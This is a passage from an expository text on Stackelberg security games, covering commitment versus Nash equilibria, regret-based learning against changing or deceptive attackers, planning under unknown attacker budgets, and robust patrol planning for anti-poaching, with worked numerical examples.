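| **Defender's loss** | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| **Attacker's gain** | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Against the minimax defence (0.6, 0.4, 0), the attacker's expected gain is 0.8 at site 1, 2.4 at site 2 and 1 at site 3, so it strikes site 2 and the defender loses 2.4 on average.

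A defender who knows the attacker's preferences can lose less by guarding site 2 more often. With guard probabilities of (0.34, 0.66, 0), the attacker expects to gain 1.32 at site 1 and 1.36 at site 2, so it still strikes site 2, but the defender's expected loss falls to 1.36.

The saving depends on predicting the attacker's behaviour correctly. If the attacker strikes site 1 after all, the second defence loses 3.96 on average, while the minimax defence never loses more than 2.4.

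### Committing to a visible defence

The better defence works because the attacker sees the guard probabilities before choosing a target, as in the Stackelberg model. The defender commits to the probabilities that make the attacker's best choice least harmful to the defender. In the example, the defender should shift guard probability towards site 2 until the attacker is about to switch to site 1, which happens at (1/3, 2/3, 0), where either site gives the attacker a payoff of 4/3.

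The attacker is indifferent at exactly that point, and the defender would lose 4 from a strike on site 1. Game theorists usually assume that the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour, and call the result a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. The assumption is fairly harmless here, because shifting the guard slightly towards site 1 makes the attacker strictly prefer site 2. The defender can therefore bring its loss as close to 4/3 as it likes.

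If neither side sees the other's choice before choosing, the equilibrium guard probabilities are the same, but the attacker strikes site 1 with probability 0.4 and site 2 with probability 0.6, and the defender loses 2.4. The defender therefore does better when the attacker can observe the guard probabilities, whereas in a zero-sum game this makes no difference.

### When the best commitment is also an equilibrium defence

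A defender may not know whether the attacker is watching. This doesn't affect the choice of defence if the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, as it is in the example. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that the best commitment is always such a strategy if the attacker has a single strike and any resource that can protect a group of sites can also protect any part of the group.

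The proof begins by turning the game into a zero-sum one. Let D(i) be the loss that protecting site i prevents, G(i) the gain it takes away from the attacker, a(i) the probability of an attack there, and x(i) the site's coverage. The defender ranks defences by the sum of a(i)D(i)x(i) over all sites. In the zero-sum game, the defender's loss equals the attacker's gain, so G(i) replaces D(i). If the attack probabilities are also replaced with numbers proportional to a(i)D(i)/G(i), the new sum is proportional to the old one, and the defender ranks all defences in the same order. The two games therefore have the same equilibrium defences, which are those that minimise the attacker's best gain.

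In the example, the attack (0.4, 0.6, 0) becomes (2/3, 1/3, 0), which is the equilibrium attack in a zero-sum game with site values of 2, 4 and 1.

The second step shows that the best commitment also minimises the attacker's best gain. Suppose a commitment leaves the attacker more than this minimum. The defender could switch to a defence that achieves the minimum, then reduce coverage of the targets the attacker favoured under the original commitment until they are just barely the most attractive again. Those targets would still have more protection than before, so the defender would lose less, and the original commitment was therefore not the best. This step needs the condition on partial groups because the defender has to reduce coverage one site at a time.

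Air marshals do not satisfy that condition, because they have to fly complete tours. *Stackelberg vs. Nash* gives an example with one resource that covers either sites 1 and 2 or sites 3 and 4. The defender hardly minds an attack on site 1 but badly wants to avoid one on site 2. If the defender covers sites 1 and 2 more than half the time, the attacker switches from site 1 to site 2, so the best commitment spends the other half of the time at sites 3 and 4. The attacker never attacks sites 3 and 4, so in the simultaneous game the defender would always cover sites 1 and 2. In the paper's experiments, such differences between the best commitment and the simultaneous-game strategy were extremely rare when the attacker had one strike.

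The first step lets a planner find an equilibrium defence in a one-strike game that is not zero-sum by putting the attacker's gains in the payoff matrix and running any of the zero-sum methods. The computed value is then an upper limit on the attacker's gain, but the defender's loss may be larger. Under the defence (1/3, 2/3, 0), the attacker gains at most 4/3, but the defender could lose 4.

### Deterrence and several strikes

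With several strikes, the best commitment and the equilibrium defence often differ. *Stackelberg vs. Nash* has an example with one guard and two strikes:

| | Defender's loss, open / guarded | Attacker's gain, open / guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Site 1** | 11 / 10 | 3 / 1 |
| **Site 2** | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| **Site 3** | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

A guard at site 1 prevents very little damage but makes the site much less attractive to the attacker. The best commitment guards the three sites with probabilities (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which is just enough to make the attacker strike sites 2 and 3. In the simultaneous game, the guard cannot influence the attacker's choice and so has no reason to stand at site 1. The equilibrium defence is (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the attacker always strikes site 1 and one of the other two.

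The expected losses show what is at stake if the defender is wrong about whether the attacker is watching:

| Defence | Attacker watches first | Attacker plays the simultaneous equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 5 | 12.83 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Here the commitment is the better choice. It raises the defender's loss by 0.33 if the attacker isn't watching and lowers it by 7.5 if the attacker is. However, *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) proves that computing the best commitment is NP-hard when the attacker has several strikes, although an equilibrium of the simultaneous game can be computed in polynomial time.

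### Why self-play can miss the equilibrium

The proof that no-regret play approaches equilibrium adds the two players' regrets and relies on their payoffs cancelling. If the defender's loss differs from the attacker's gain, the payoffs do not cancel, and both regrets can approach zero while the average strategies stay far from equilibrium.

In a game that is not zero-sum, players can have no regret even though their average strategies are not an equilibrium. Suppose two police forces each choose site 1 or site 2 every day. Both gain 2 if they meet at site 1, both gain 1 if they meet at site 2, and otherwise they gain nothing. If they go to site 1 together on odd days and site 2 together on even days, each averages 1.5. Neither has any regret, because going to site 1 every day would have averaged 1 and going to site 2 every day would have averaged 0.5. But each force's average strategy is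 an even split, and the best reply to an even split is always to go to site 1. The forces did well because they coordinated, and averaging each strategy separately loses that information.

Vanishing regret guarantees a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over pairs of choices, such as "both at site 1" and "both at site 2" with equal probability, in which neither player would gain by switching in advance to a fixed choice. In general, finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is *PPAD-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

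One-strike security games avoid this difficulty through their link to a zero-sum game, but the link no longer holds when the defender may face several types of attacker. Rescaling the attack probabilities can change the total weight of each type's attacks, but that weight is fixed by the probability of the type.

Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether an equilibrium can still be computed in polynomial time when only the attacker knows its own type. The defender has r identical resources, each of which can protect any one site, and the attacker strikes one site. The attacker's type is random, with known probabilities, and each type has its own gains. Conitzer first prepared the problem for a research programme in 2015 and posed it again in October 2026.

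In ordinary two-player games with listed strategies, the best commitment can be found in polynomial time, while finding an equilibrium is hard. Here the order of difficulty seems to be reversed. In *Catcher-Evader Games*, Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard, and they give an equilibrium algorithm that runs well in experiments, though nobody has proved that it always finishes in polynomial time. Conitzer cites a 2026 result by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra that in typical games of this kind, any equilibrium defence forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium attack. A defender would then not have to worry about choosing the wrong equilibrium defence.

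### Attackers who change from day to day

A defender who faces a series of different attackers can learn during operations, but ordinary regret is a misleading measure when the attackers respond to the defence. In the example with guard probabilities (0.34, 0.66, 0), every recorded strike is on site 2. If the defender had guarded site 2 every day, the attacker would have moved to site 1, causing a loss of 6 per day. Ordinary regret is calculated as if the strikes would have stayed on site 2, so guarding it every day appears to prevent every loss.

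In *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015), Balcan, Blum and colleagues proposed a better comparison. They hold the sequence of attackers fixed, rather than the sequence of attacks, and measure how well the best fixed defence would have done if each attacker had responded to it. Each attacker belongs to one of k known types, and an adversary chooses the sequence in advance.

Hedge does not apply directly, because there are infinitely many mixed defences and a tiny change in coverage can send an attacker to a different target. Balcan and colleagues divide the coverage vectors into regions in which every attacker type has a fixed favourite target. Within a region, the defender's payoff is linear, so some corner is the best point, or the best points lie next to it if an attacker who is indifferent between targets there picks the one worse for the defender. There are finitely many corners, so a standard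 no-regret rule can choose among them.

With n sites and T rounds, the total regret grows as follows, apart from constants:

The regret bound is √(T n² k ln(nk)) if the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, and T^(2/3) n k (ln(nk))^(1/3) if the defender sees only which site the attacker struck.

For ten sites, three attacker types and payoffs between −1 and 1, these formulas give about 100,000 rounds to reach an average regret of 0.1 in the first case and about 92 million in the second. At one attack a day, even 100,000 rounds would take nearly 280 years. Balcan and colleagues also prove that no rule can make the average regret approach zero if the attackers' types are unrestricted.

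Later methods brought the second rate close to √T. The method by Chen and colleagues, which handles attackers whose numbers and strikes keep changing, reaches √T exactly. At that rate, the defender needs 100 times as many rounds to cut the average regret to a tenth, instead of 1,000 times as many.

If the defender learns every attacker's type and number of strikes afterwards, it can keep a count of each combination. It then uses an integer program to find the best defence against those counts, with random noise added as in follow the perturbed leader. An attacker who gains an extra strike keeps its previous targets and adds the next most attractive one, which helps keep the integer program small.

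### Attackers who fake their preferences

In some learning methods, the defender tries different defences, observes how a single attacker responds, and works out the best commitment. An attacker who knows this can fake its responses. In the three-site example, it could act as if it valued the sites at 6, 4 and 1. The defender would conclude that the game is zero-sum and adopt the minimax defence (0.6, 0.4, 0). The attacker could then keep striking site 2, which is consistent with the faked values, and both its gain and the defender's loss would rise from 4/3 to 2.4.

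*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that when an attacker has one strike and the defender can assign guards to any sites, the attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to the minimax defence. If that defence guards every site some of the time but none all the time, every optimal lie has this effect. The defender could have computed the minimax defence without learning anything about the attacker, so the learning is wasted.

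The deception does not push the loss above v, though, because the defender chooses the best commitment for the preferences it has observed, and the minimax defence is always available. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps pretending after the learning ends. If it stopped, a defender who had settled on the minimax defence would still lose at most v.

Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender announce a *policy*, which specifies a defence for each set of preferences the attacker might display, instead of simply playing the best commitment for whatever it has learned. In the example, the policy might set the defence to (0.59, 0.41, 0) in response to the zero-sum lie. An attacker with site values of 6, 4 and 1 would then strike site 1, so a lying attacker would have to do the same. Its true gain there is only 0.82, so it no longer benefits from this lie. The drawback is that the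 defender now loses 2.46 instead of 2.4 to an attacker who really has those preferences.

They give a polynomial-time algorithm for the best policy by their own measure of quality, and a heuristic for when the defender has no list of the attacker's possible preferences. In randomly generated games, both did significantly better than ignoring the deception.

### An unknown budget

A defender who does not know the attacker's budget can plan for the largest plausible one, but this is wasteful if the attacker turns out to be weaker.

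*Minimax regret* is a compromise in which the planner chooses the defence whose largest regret over all plausible budgets is smallest. Here, regret means the loss beyond what the best defence for the attacker's true budget would have allowed. If the guard protects site 1 with probability p and site 2 otherwise, the regret is 4p − 2.4 for one strike and 5/3 − 2p for two, as long as p is between 0.6 and 5/6. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p ≈ 0.678.

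| Guard probabilities | Loss to one strike | Loss to two strikes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 2.40 | 4.80 | 0.47 |
| (0.678, 0.322, 0) | 2.71 | 4.64 | 0.31 |
| (5/6, 1/6, 0) | 3.33 | 4.33 | 0.93 |

The compromise does not achieve the lowest worst-case loss, so a defender who could survive a loss of 4.4 but not 4.6 should plan for two strikes instead.

Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, compare the same two approaches for an organisation that chooses among eight cryptographic algorithms. The attacker sees which algorithm is in use and picks methods of attack within a budget. The organisation knows only that the budget is 11, 15, 20, 25 or 30. The table shows its utility (higher is better) at the two extremes:

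| Plan | Budget is 11 | Budget is 30 | Largest regret over all five budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the true budget | 70.2 | 19.1 | 0 |
| Planned for the largest budget | 43.9 | 19.1 | 26.3 |
| Planned for the smallest budget | 70.2 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| Minimax regret | 66.9 | 15.8 | 3.3 |

Planning for the largest budget loses a lot if the attacker turns out to be weak. Minimax regret avoids most of that loss but does 3.3 worse against the strongest attacker. Planning for the weakest attacker did almost as well here, but that result depends on the particular payoffs, and the approach would be dangerous as a general rule.

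The figures illustrate the method but should not guide anyone's choice of encryption. Both the equilibrium and the minimax-regret plan use SHA-256 40% of the time, but SHA-256 is a hash function and cannot encrypt a message. The model also measures an attack's effort by the logarithm of its number of operations, and adds these logarithms when attacks are combined. Two attacks of 2¹² and 2¹³ operations therefore use up a budget of 25, as if they took 2²⁵ operations together, when they take about 2^13.6. Randomising also serves a different purpose than in the three-site game. The attacker sees the draw, so randomising hides nothing and only helps the organisation stay within its limits on average cost and on the use of related algorithms.

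If the planner can assign probabilities to the budgets, it can minimise the average loss instead. The game remains zero-sum, with the attacker's strategy now specifying an attack for each budget, so the earlier methods still apply. In the three-site game, the best defence switches abruptly from the one-strike defence (0.6, 0.4, 0) to the two-strike defence when the probability of two strikes passes 2/3. At equal odds the defender loses 3.6 on average, compared with about 3.37 if it could find out the budget each day, so that information is worth about 0.23 per day.

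In *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, McCann and Dahan make this kind of calculation for drug smuggling through seaports. An inspector allocates scanners, dogs and other resources of varying reliability, while a smuggler hides items of different values in locations with limited space. Each side knows only the probabilities of the other's possible resources. McCann and Dahan show how to compute an equilibrium in polynomial time. In their case study, reducing the inspector's uncertainty about shipments raises the value of seized drugs by up to $20.04 million a year in California and $7.38 million in Florida.

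They also find that the equilibrium strategies do not depend on how reliable the inspector's equipment is, so the inspector has no reason to keep that reliability secret. The approach relies on accurate probabilities. A planner who wrongly thinks a two-strike attack is unlikely will choose the one-strike defence and lose 4.8 if a two-strike attack comes.

### Staying close to a learned model

Rangers often have years of records of where poachers set snares. They ignore this evidence if they plan for the worst possible poacher, but relying entirely on a forecast leaves them exposed if the forecast is wrong.

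Suppose past records suggest that the attacker in the original three-site game strikes the sites with probabilities (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The best reply is to guard site 2 every time, which loses 1.0 on average, compared with 1.84 for the minimax defence. But an attacker who notices the pattern can strike site 1 and inflict a loss of 6. A simple compromise is to assume that the attacker follows the records except for some fraction of the time, when it makes the most damaging strike against the chosen defence. In this example, the defender should always guard site 2 if that fraction is below about 19% and play the minimax defence if it is above.

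*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to learn the distribution of poaching across a park from past patrols and landscape features. The defender then prepares for the worst distribution within a fixed relative-entropy distance of this forecast. That distribution is the forecast with the probability of each attack pattern multiplied by an exponential of the damage, then rescaled to sum to one, much like a Hedge update.

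The program, DiffOracle, uses the double oracle method to find the patrol strategy. Each item on the adversary's list is a whole distribution of attacks within the permitted distance. Any mixture of these distributions is also within that distance, so mixing them gives the adversary no extra power.

The tests used synthetic data and records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda from 2010 to 2021. Regret measured how far a patrol plan fell short of the best plan for the true attacks. Compared with a method that treated the forecast as correct, DiffOracle reduced average regret by 62–74% and the worst regret in the test set by 59–79%. Most of this benefit probably comes from the robust planning, because the diffusion model's squared error was only about 3% lower than that of an older statistical method. The real-world test set had 31 samples, and poachers had no chance to react to the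 new patrols.

The permitted distance is hard to choose. Results were worse when it was very small, because the plan relied too heavily on the forecast, and when it was so large that the forecast hardly mattered. The guarantee covers only attackers within that distance of the forecast. If the forecast gives a site no chance of attack, no permitted distribution includes an attack there, however large the distance, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who tries something entirely new.
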